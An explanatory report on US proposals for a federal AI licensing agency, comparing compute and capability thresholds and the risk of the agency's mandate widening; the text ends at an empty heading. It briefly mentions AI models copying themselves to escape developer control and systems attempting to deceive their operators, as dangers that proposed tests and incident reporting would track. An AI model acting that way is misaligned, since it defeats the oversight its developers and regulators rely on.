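# Proposals for a US Federal AI Agency and the Risk That Its Scope Would Expand

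## The three proposals and the worry about a widening mandate

Between May 2023 and April 2024, the United States Congress received three prominent proposals for a federal body to license advanced artificial intelligence. They came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican; and the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. All three would have covered frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The senators' proposal would also have covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

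The worry about such an agency is that it would expand beyond the mandate Congress gave it. It might start by regulating a handful of very powerful systems and end up regulating a great deal of ordinary software, or it might take on problems that have little to do with the dangers that justified creating it. This is usually called mission creep. This report uses the term scope expansion to mean the growth of a regulator's reach beyond the systems or harms it was created to deal with.

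### Licences, computing power and rules

In these proposals, a licence is a government permit that a company must hold before it builds or releases a covered system, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Most regulation is looser. A registration rule only requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, while liability law lets it go ahead without telling anyone and answer in court if somebody gets hurt. At the Senate hearing where Altman made his proposal, Hawley argued for lawsuits, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (Hendrix 2023, in *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who was also testifying, answered that litigation can take a decade or more.

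A licensing law must specify which software it covers, because nobody proposes to license all of it. It could use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough measure of capability. Kraus explains in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that models improve markedly when developers use more computing power to process more data; researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips in 2012, and the top models now take tens of thousands. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach it. A law could instead use a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, such as helping someone create a biological weapon.

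Rulemaking is an agency's power to issue binding rules under a statute without a new act of Congress. Typically Congress sets the goal and the limits, the agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments, and the final rule binds companies much as a statute would. A court can strike the rule down if the agency has gone beyond what Congress allowed. For several senators, this rulemaking power was the main attraction of an agency. Peter Welch of Vermont told the 2023 hearing that Congress could not possibly keep up with the speed of technology. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted a body "more nimble and smarter than Congress".

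### From a Senate hearing to a draft bill

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as the senior Republican. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He did not name an agency in the statement, and he left open the important choice between licensing and registration.

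The agency came up during questioning, when Graham compared AI with nuclear power. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can build a nuclear plant, and Graham asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and also agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to revoke the licence. Later, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He then proposed safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Finally, he proposed audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. These proposals were a spoken answer with no legal standing, and Altman offered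 no statutory language.

Four months later Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation. The document database AGORA's entry for the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates it to September 7, while the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) dates the announcement to September 8. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is an outline of roughly 500 words, not a bill, and covers licensing in five sentences. Companies developing covered models would register with an independent oversight body. To qualify for a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies that sought licences, and would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. It would also report on the economic effects of AI and run a public database of models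 and the harms they had caused. A conflict-of-interest rule for staff was meant to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator.

In those five sentences, the senators did not say who would appoint the body's leaders or on what grounds it could turn an applicant down. They used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, so it is unclear whether a company with all the right programmes would be entitled to a licence or would still need the body's approval. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also noted press reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill.

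The Center for AI Policy wrote the full text of a proposed law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It posted the text on its website in March, inviting congressional offices to use "part or all" of it (Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024), and formally announced it in a press release on April 9 (Center for AI Policy's *Release*, 2024). The text was model legislation, a draft that an outside group offers to lawmakers, and no member of Congress had introduced it. It would have set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with powers over permits, hardware monitoring, and emergencies.

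The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as Zvi, went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*, and the machinery he describes is far more elaborate than anything in the other two proposals. The President would appoint the head of the Administration and the Senate would confirm the choice. The draft sorts AI systems into tiers of concern, and developers in the upper tiers would need separate permits for four things:

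- the collection of chips on which they train;
- the training run itself;
- possession of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- deployment of the finished model to a particular set of users.

A substantial change to any of these would mean a new application, with a short fast-track form for specialised tools such as weather forecasting.

Three-member panels of human officials called "AI Judges" would score each application against a list of criteria and decide within 60 days. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. The Administration would also track high-performance chips. Developers would face civil liability for harm, and prison sentences for offenses such as training a model after the panel had rejected their application. In an emergency, the government could halt all frontier work.

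Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". The passage Zvi quotes contains no legal argument, but the phrase "prior restraint" fits the design's unusual requirement that applicants get permission before acting. Zvi supported most of the bill's core ideas but disliked how much discretion it gave the officials granting permits. The applicant's reputation would count towards the score, so a company could follow every written rule and still be denied a permit.

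As of December 2026 Congress has created no such agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that lawmakers were still weighing many measures of their own, while the Trump administration was already holding back releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money, as Kraus announced in its newsletter and a former employee confirmed in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*.

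### IBM's case for the agencies that already exist

At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, presented the main alternative. She asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Montgomery gave elections as an example of a high-risk use. Companies in high-risk areas would have to assess the effects of their systems, including testing for bias, and show how they had done so. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Montgomery cited the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, as a law that takes a similar approach.

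On this view, a new agency would mostly cause delay. Montgomery said existing regulators had been clear that they could already act on AI within their own fields. A bank that discriminates in granting credit, for example, already breaks the law whether a person or a program makes the decision. When Graham pressed her on whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said she did not think so, but she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

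The senators were not persuaded. Christopher Coons of Delaware replied that the existing bodies lacked the resources and many of the legal powers they would need. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii objected to classifying AI tools by use, arguing that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so a regulator looking only at uses would struggle to know in advance which product to worry about. Cory Booker of New Jersey noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, some of them created for the purpose, and asked whether Montgomery could imagine a specialised, nimble agency for AI as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said, then returned to the skills and resources that Congress would need to provide.

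Better funding for regulators doesn't seem to answer Hirono's objection, which concerns the nature of general-purpose models. Coons's point is a weaker case for a new agency, because Congress could answer it by giving existing agencies more money and wider powers, both of which a new agency would also need. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal conceded that even if Congress created ten new agencies, companies would run circles around them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

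IBM's approach is broader in some respects than a threshold set at the frontier. A rule about hiring decisions, for example, would cover a small employer that uses a simple screening program. But IBM's approach divides authority among different bodies, so that no single body has general power over AI.

Where to house a regulator is also a separate question from what it should regulate. An acquaintance of Zvi's with government experience read the 2024 model bill and thought an existing agency could handle its permits better than a new one. Zvi left the matter open, since a new agency might move fast and attract talent more easily. Later drafts in Congress have tended to use existing institutions. Hawley and Blumenthal's own later bill assigns the testing of advanced systems to the Department of Energy, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

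### Three routes to a wider scope

The authority can expand in three ways, regardless of which body holds it, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

A fixed licensing threshold can cover more companies as technology improves. Suppose Congress had set one in 2012 at the computing power used to train that year's best models, which needed two chips. The threshold would have captured the frontier of the field then, but a student project would exceed it today. As chips get faster and cheaper, more developers can afford a given amount of training, so more companies need a licence even though nobody in government has decided that they should.

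Officials can also move the boundary through rulemaking, for example by lowering a compute threshold or adding a capability to the list of dangerous ones. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy's response to the senators' framework, recommends that Congress write specific criteria into the law and then let the oversight body adjust them as it learns more. The Center's own model bill has the Administration review its thresholds every year. An agency needs some power to adjust the boundary so that it can raise a threshold that technology has made too low, but unless Congress limits that power to one direction, the agency can also use it to cover more systems. Fixing the threshold in the statute removes that discretion, but the agency's scope then grows as more systems cross the threshold, until Congress acts.

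The remaining way for the mandate to widen is through the agency's purpose. An agency that Congress created to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, may come to deal with employment, privacy, copyright or election misinformation. It could do this without covering any more models, by demanding more from the companies it already licenses. Permit criteria are an obvious place to add such demands, and Zvi thought the model bill's points system "ripe for abuse and mission creep".

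Much of this pressure would come from legislators. Near the end of the 2023 hearing, Hawley read out the harms he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Welch wanted one agency to handle both AI and social media, including privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation, though he added that Congress would have to define and limit its work. The September framework built some of that breadth into the oversight body's original mandate, which included a duty to report on AI's effects on employment.

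## Which AI systems each proposal would have covered

### Altman's compute line and capability line

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told Altman that any law would need to define what it regulated, and asked him to try writing a definition. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman replied that the easiest threshold would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, though it would have to move up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Congress would list the capabilities that would require a model's developer to get a licence. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects could continue to work below the threshold under "a different framework". He didn't describe that framework, but he told Welch later in the hearing that smaller developers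 would still have to comply with some requirements, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Ossoff then asked which capabilities should count. Altman wanted to follow up in writing, but when pressed he offered two examples: the ability to help create novel biological agents, and the ability to persuade or manipulate people or influence their behaviour or beliefs.

Few systems would meet Altman's biological test. Almost any fluent chatbot can influence someone's behaviour, for example by persuading them to choose a different restaurant, and so would meet his other test. To exclude ordinary chatbots, Congress would have to set a threshold for influence, perhaps based on how far a model shifts people's opinions compared with a skilled human persuader. Altman suggested no such measure. Minutes later, answering a question about children, he told Ossoff that "these systems" could already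 influence people "in obvious and in very nuanced ways". By that description, ChatGPT already met the influence test when he proposed it.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer to Hirono. She had said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme for a technology so vast, and that a rule about labelling AI-generated images, which Altman had just recommended, didn't need one. Altman agreed. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. He probably had in mind a level of persuasion far beyond ChatGPT's, but a statute based on his spoken wording would still have covered ChatGPT.

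Welch's proposed agency would not have needed either kind of threshold, because its mandate would have started from harms such as privacy violations, bias and disinformation, which a small company with an old algorithm can cause just as OpenAI can. Welch compared it with the bodies that Congress created to oversee the railroads and Wall Street, which regulate whole industries. He also took up Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors and said that nobody should build "an AI system" without a licence. Altman called this "a great analogy", presumably endorsing the comparison with reactors and not a licence for every AI system, since he had just told Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But by then the speakers had stopped mentioning the limit to large systems.

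Marcus was frightened by AutoGPT, an open-source program that gives a language model access to the internet and to source code. He wanted an outside agency to check such a product for cybersecurity risks before release. A threshold based on training compute would not cover AutoGPT, because its makers connected an existing model to other tools and didn't need a large training run of their own.

### The senators' two categories

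According to AGORA's copy of the text, the Hawley–Blumenthal framework would have required a company to register if it developed either "sophisticated" general-purpose AI, with GPT-4 as the senators' example, or a model that customers put to "high-risk" uses such as facial recognition. The second category has no minimum size, cost or capability, so the framework was never limited to the most capable systems. Facial recognition is much older than GPT-4, and a small team can train a face-matching program on a few chips.

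The senators seem to have intended this breadth. In his opening remarks at the May hearing, Blumenthal said that some uses of AI were risky enough to restrict or even ban, and he singled out commercial invasions of privacy and decisions that affect people's livelihoods. A compute threshold doesn't address harms like these, because a face-matching program can lead the police to arrest the wrong person regardless of how much computation went into training it.

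The senators defined neither "sophisticated" nor "high-risk". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, is the only guide to what they meant by "sophisticated". If the word means "at least as capable as GPT-4", the category grows every time another developer catches up, but if it means "near the frontier", GPT-4 itself dropped out long ago. A later paragraph of the framework gives a clue to the meaning of "high-risk". It calls for notice and a right to human review when companies use AI in "high-risk or consequential situations", particularly for decisions that go against someone. Hiring, lending and insurance could all fit that description.

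It is also odd that the developer has to register, since the customer's use makes the model high-risk. A company selling a general image-recognition model could need a licence because a police department had bought a copy.

### The 2024 model bill's tiers

The Center for AI Policy gave its bill numbers. Zvi quotes the definitions, which sort AI systems by level of concern:

- A low-concern system used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run. Its developer has no duties.
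- A medium-concern system used 10^24 FLOP or more and doesn't qualify for a higher tier. The drafters' rationale was that such a system has a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks.
- A high-concern system either has such a capability already or is "at or very near the frontier of AI development". Its developer needs all four permits.
- The Administration would have had 12 months to define an extremely high-concern system, and 30 months to write the rules for deploying one.

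The 10^24 figure was only a starting value, which the Administration could later change.

A developer in the medium tier would register a training plan before starting. The plan would give the developer's identity, the system's purpose, the most compute the developer would use, the location of the training and the system's final scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Zvi found it weird to ask for scores before training had begun. The developer would then test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report the result.

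Zvi describes this trigger without naming the benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks could have changed a model's tier. Meta released Llama 3 70B nine days after the Center announced the bill. It reported that the model scored 79.5% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, before being trained to follow instructions, and 82% afterward. If MMLU had been on the list, that routine training would have moved the model from the medium tier, with its monthly tests, to the tier that required permits. A much harder benchmark in its place would have left the model in the medium tier.

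The drafters meant the two-page fast-track form to ease the burden on narrow tools. Their examples were self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, the search for mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Most of these would fall well below 10^24 FLOP and so would need no form. The form was for narrow tools that fell in the high-concern tier, for instance because a company had built its recommendation engine by adapting a frontier model. The company still had to submit an application, though a shorter one, so the Administration kept its authority over the tool.

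Zvi thought the list got less convincing towards the end, since an image generator "can absolutely do scary stuff". He objected that a system's danger depends mostly on what it can do, whatever its developer says it is for. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Zvi's request, worried that a powerful model intended for a narrow task might turn out to have broad capabilities. Robins's example was a program for predicting supply and demand. The best way to make such predictions might be to model the future of the whole planet, and a system that could do that wouldn't be narrow in any useful sense.

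### Four systems under the three tests

The proposals can be compared on particular systems by using a rule of thumb to estimate training compute. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

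Meta trained Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters, so its training compute comes to 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other two systems are hypothetical. The police face-recognition tool has 50 million parameters and is trained on 10 million photographs, each split into about 200 pieces, with 20 passes through the full set. The frontier model has a trillion parameters and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. Those two numbers are a guess at the scale of a current system, because the leading developers rarely publish such figures.

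| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Altman's 2023 proposal | Hawley–Blumenthal framework | 2024 model bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | Only if influencing beliefs counts | Unclear; general-purpose but weaker than GPT-4 | Low concern, no duties |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Only if influencing beliefs counts | Arguable; closer to GPT-4 | Medium concern; permits if it scores 80% on a listed benchmark |
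| Police face-recognition tool | 1.2 × 10^19 | No | Yes | Low concern, no duties |
| Current frontier model | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | High concern, four permits |

All three proposals would have covered the frontier model. They differ most on the police tool, which used about 80,000 times less compute than the model bill's lowest threshold. Only the senators' proposal would have required a license for it.

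The two Llama models show how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover more models. Meta kept the parameter count the same but trained on seven and a half times as much text, and within nine months its 70-billion-parameter model went from below the bill's medium-tier threshold to more than six times that threshold. Llama 3 70B was a strong model but not at the frontier. It used about an eighth of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a level no publicly known model had exceeded as of April 2024, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI in Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. The medium tier began at a fiftieth of that level, or 10^24 FLOP, which Zvi thought was too low.

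Llama 3 is also an open model, with weights that Meta publishes for anyone to download, and Altman had wanted to leave open models alone. Under the model bill, officials could not have automatically rejected a high-concern open model. They would have had to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody could recall the model after its release. Zvi thought these assurances meant little. By his count, a model with public weights would fail five of the eight considerations for a deployment permit, including the developer's plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. He concluded that publishing the weights of a high-concern model would have to be illegal, and he was content with that.

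### How a fixed line drifts

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that several flagship systems had passed 10^25 FLOP by February 2025. European law presumes that models above this compute threshold pose systemic risk. The EU AI Act's preamble allows for this growth in compute by calling for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and for benchmarks to supplement it.

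A fixed compute threshold can bring in more and more companies while missing some of the models it was meant to catch. Meta trained a smaller version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on the same 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 2 70B and well within the model bill's unregulated tier. Yet it scored within a few points of Llama 2 70B on MMLU with about a ninth of the parameters. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, models with a given ability fall below a threshold that once covered them. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on these thresholds, warns that this may make definitions based on operations unsustainable.

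A benchmark trigger doesn't have the second problem, because an efficient model that scores 80% is covered however little compute it used. But the number of models it covers only grows, because the questions stay the same while models improve. A score that only frontier models reach one year is ordinary a few years later. Of the tests in the model bill, only the phrase "at or very near the frontier" adjusts as models improve, and it does so by leaving officials to decide what "near" means.

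### The lines the same backers drew later

All three backers later proposed something different. The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a revised draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29 of that year. It applied only to the largest general-purpose systems, and exempted narrow AI with limited applications and any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. Narrow tools in the 2024 bill's high-concern tier, for which that bill would have required the two-page form, would now need no permit. Covered systems would still need one, but independent auditors would first have to confirm that the developer's safeguards were adequate. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more before allowing deployment. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) page lists "Permitting based on independent private audits" first among its policies.

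If a chip performing a quadrillion operations a second rents for $3 an hour, $1 billion would buy roughly 1.2 × 10^27 operations, more than a thousand times the 2024 bill's lowest threshold. At that price, training Llama 3 70B would cost about $5 million, and training the invented frontier model in the table would cost about $500 million. Whether the frontier model's developer was covered would depend on whether the $1 billion referred to a single model or to everything the developer spent on training, which the Center's announcement doesn't specify.

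A $1 billion threshold also exempts more computing as prices fall, unlike a threshold set in computing operations, so small companies stay exempt without anyone having to amend the law. This is also relevant to the concern that licensing would entrench the largest companies. The drawback is that a dangerous capability may become cheap enough to fall below the threshold.

OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asked Congress to write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then override the states. One of these laws was New York's RAISE Act, with its threshold of 10^26 operations. The company also wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, whereas Altman had described a new licensing agency to Kennedy.

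Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29 of that year. The bill replaced both of their 2023 categories with a compute threshold, defining an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The definition no longer names facial recognition. It also apparently excludes GPT-4, which the senators had cited in 2023 as an example of what needed a licence, since *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* puts that model's estimated training compute below 10^26.

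Under the act, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers of covered systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This isn't a licence in the usual sense, because the ban on deployment applies to developers who don't cooperate, and the text has no provision for keeping a system off the market because it did badly in the tests. Licensing could still return, since the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommended licensing requirements and, if necessary, a new agency.

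The senators put tight limits on changes to the threshold. The Secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but it has no effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". That takes a vote of both chambers and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, as any new statute does. The Secretary's role is therefore close to advisory. Officials couldn't lower the threshold on their own authority to reach more companies, or raise it if 10^26 became common. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would have to revisit the whole arrangement even if they had ignored every proposed rule.

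The bill counts a company as a developer if it "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a small firm that reworked a very large open model could fall under the programme. It also leaves open whether later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold but counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original run. More models would reach the threshold under that rule, because developers can do a lot of training after the original run.

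The bill defines harms more broadly than it defines the systems covered. The programme would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or "healthy labor markets". Senator Hawley's office put labour protections alongside national security when it announced the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The programme could therefore spend much of its time on AI's effects on jobs without testing any system below 10^26.

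In September 2026 the senators were pressing for this bill, not a revival of their licensing framework. Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) reported that the senators had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote, citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

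## Who could change the boundary afterwards

Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to move up or down as algorithms improved. He didn't say who would move it, but presumably it would have been the agency he described to Kennedy. The Hawley–Blumenthal framework has no procedure for revising either of its two categories, and it leaves "sophisticated" and "high-risk" undefined. If Congress had enacted those terms, the oversight body could have covered more companies without such a procedure by interpreting the terms more broadly.

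The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill included a procedure for changing the boundary. It would have let the agency it proposed make rules and update technical definitions, and several clauses would have made it easier to tighten a rule than to relax one.

### The one-way ratchet

The head of the Administration would have to review the thresholds for the high-concern tier, where developers would need permits, by September 1 each year and fix any that were not adequate. Zvi argued that the test should be symmetrical, something like "adequate and necessary", so that officials would also have to fix a threshold that no longer made sense. The clause requires action only when a threshold is too lax, though it doesn't forbid raising one.

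The Administrator would also have defined the top tier, for systems of extremely high concern. When writing the deployment rules for that tier, officials would have considered whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe, and whether the system was "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi thought no system in that tier could pass such tests with current methods, so in practice the agency's definition would have determined where a ban began.

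The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency rule by joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form. Major rules normally take effect only after 60 days.

The model bill weakened both protections. The Administrator could have skipped the 60 days by determining that delay would make a major security risk harder to contain. Current law has an exception for emergencies, but the President must invoke it by executive order. The bill gave that decision to the head of the agency that had written the rule. Zvi found this reasonable, partly because he believed a court could review the determination. Court review is doubtful, since the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it.

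The bill would also have treated a rule as new if it changed one "material threshold or material consequence" by at least 20%. Suppose Congress had cancelled a rule that lowered a compute threshold to 5 × 10^23 operations. The Administrator could have reissued it at 4 × 10^23, stricter than the version Congress rejected, and put it into force at once. Keeping the threshold the same and raising a fine from $1 million to $1.2 million would probably also have made the rule count as new. To cancel the reissued rule, Congress would have needed a second resolution, which a President who agreed with the Administrator could have vetoed. Training compute rose by far more than 20% from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, so moving a threshold by a fifth would rarely change which models it covered.

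Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, wrote on social media that this part of the bill was a six-paragraph attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Zvi had skipped the section on a first reading and relied on a summary by Google's Gemini model. After reading the text Chilson quoted, Zvi defended most of it but conceded that the 20% clause was "clearly shenanigans" and should be removed. He suggested that the agency instead flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly send it back or accept it.

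The bias toward stricter rules is clearest in the clause on judicial review. Normally a court can set aside a rule as arbitrary if officials haven't given a reasoned explanation for it. Under the model bill, a court could have weakened or set aside a rule that made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the rule exceeded the Administrator's authority. This standard of proof lies between the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. To win on the first ground, a company challenging a lowered threshold would have had to prove that systems nobody had built yet were safe, while anyone challenging a raised threshold would have faced only the ordinary test.

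Zvi's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at this clause. He disliked the clause but thought the two exceptions left the courts enough room to stop real abuses.

In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Chilson objected to a "one-way ratchet clause" that let the Administrator update rules but made it difficult to weaken them. He added that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose them and weaken Congress's control over its budget. Its employees could face prosecution for wilfully refusing to carry out their duties. He also wrote that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. That claim is overstated, because Congress could still have cancelled any rule after it took effect.

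### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court could also stop an agency from stretching its mandate. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must "speak clearly" to let an agency make decisions of vast economic and political significance, wording that *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes from an earlier case about the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court relied partly on the doctrine when it blocked a pandemic moratorium on evictions and a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. In 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it used the doctrine against the Obama administration's plan for cutting emissions from power plants. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a threat to any federal action on AI.

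A court might accept the model bill's Administration requiring permits from a handful of frontier developers, but object if officials extended the requirement to hundreds of smaller ones. The bill addressed this risk in a paragraph headed "Major Questions Doctrine", which stated that Congress intended to delegate the power to reduce the major security risks of advanced, general-purpose AI by any method in the act. The paragraph also authorised the Administration to make policy judgments about safety measures and directed courts to interpret the act broadly.

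This is a sensible response to the doctrine, because the Court asks for a clear statement. It would also have strengthened the ratchet, because a court instructed to read the Administrator's authority broadly would seldom agree with a challenger that a stricter rule exceeded it. The paragraph's one real limit is that it delegates power only over major security risks. An Administrator who used permits to regulate hiring or copyright would have had trouble finding support in it. The agency would have had much more freedom over which systems it covered than over which harms it addressed.

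Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to the severability clause, which tells courts what to do if they find part of a statute unconstitutional. Usually the rest of the statute survives. The model bill would have kept the rest only where that helped to reduce major security risks. It also would have had courts amend an unconstitutional provision, rather than strike it out, to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was "too scary to follow the constitution". Zvi thought the clause was good law because courts would be carrying out Congress's intent, but he wasn't sure it was legal. American judges generally refuse to rewrite statutes, and this clause would have had them redraw the agency's boundary at the constitutional limit.

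Will Duffield objects that requiring permits would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. His objection would apply even if the thresholds could never change, but it depends on courts treating the training or release of a model as speech. Without addressing the merits, Zvi replied that libertarian critics call every bill unconstitutional, and that he would prefer a critic who could tell him which ones really were.

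### The case for broad discretion

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives some of the reasons for allowing officials so much room. It justifies the 20% clause by the "rapidly changing and highly sensitive technical landscape", and the severability clause by the danger that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow a catastrophe. In the press release announcing the bill, the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk, and that the government must be ready to "intervene rapidly" in an emergency. A year later the Center described its revised bill as roughly the minimum needed to give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival".

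If the danger is that great, there is a case for the ratchet, because an overly lax rule might lead to a disaster that nobody can undo. An overly strict rule wastes money and time only until somebody corrects it. But the model bill made that correction difficult, so those losses could have lasted for years. Chilson rejects the premise as well. He argues that people who treat human extinction as infinitely bad, however unlikely it is, will accept almost any power meant to prevent it.

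Zvi's defence was more practical. He doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology, so he wanted an agency that could quickly set new thresholds and put up temporary barriers. He also wanted the bill to give the agency more guidance and Congress to keep enough oversight to correct overreach. Jules Robins, who read the bill for Zvi, conceded that it could lead to overreach and thought better safeguards were probably available. But Robins doubted that any framework could cope with the unknowns of advanced AI without powers broad enough to risk overreach. Robins also liked that the bill gave a second official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough, which would have pushed the agency towards strictness.

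### Emergency powers

The President could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, and extending it beyond that would have required approval from Congress. During the emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or halted all frontier work. It could also have taken any other action consistent with the act that the Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson adds that the Administrator could have seized and destroyed equipment, posted guards at facilities and called on the FBI.

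Chilson and Green-Lowe disagree about how long the Administrator could have acted without the President. Chilson wrote that one official could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. Even two months is a long time for an unelected official to stop an industry. Green-Lowe also insisted that the bill covered only the most advanced and dangerous systems. His letter does not address the charge of a one-way ratchet or the complaints about Congress and the courts.

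Zvi asked critics what they would want a President to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to national security. He thought it absurd to wait for a new law. He thought the government already had the power in practice to shut such a system down, and he preferred writing that power into law to having officials use it under another name.

### Limits in the 2026 bills

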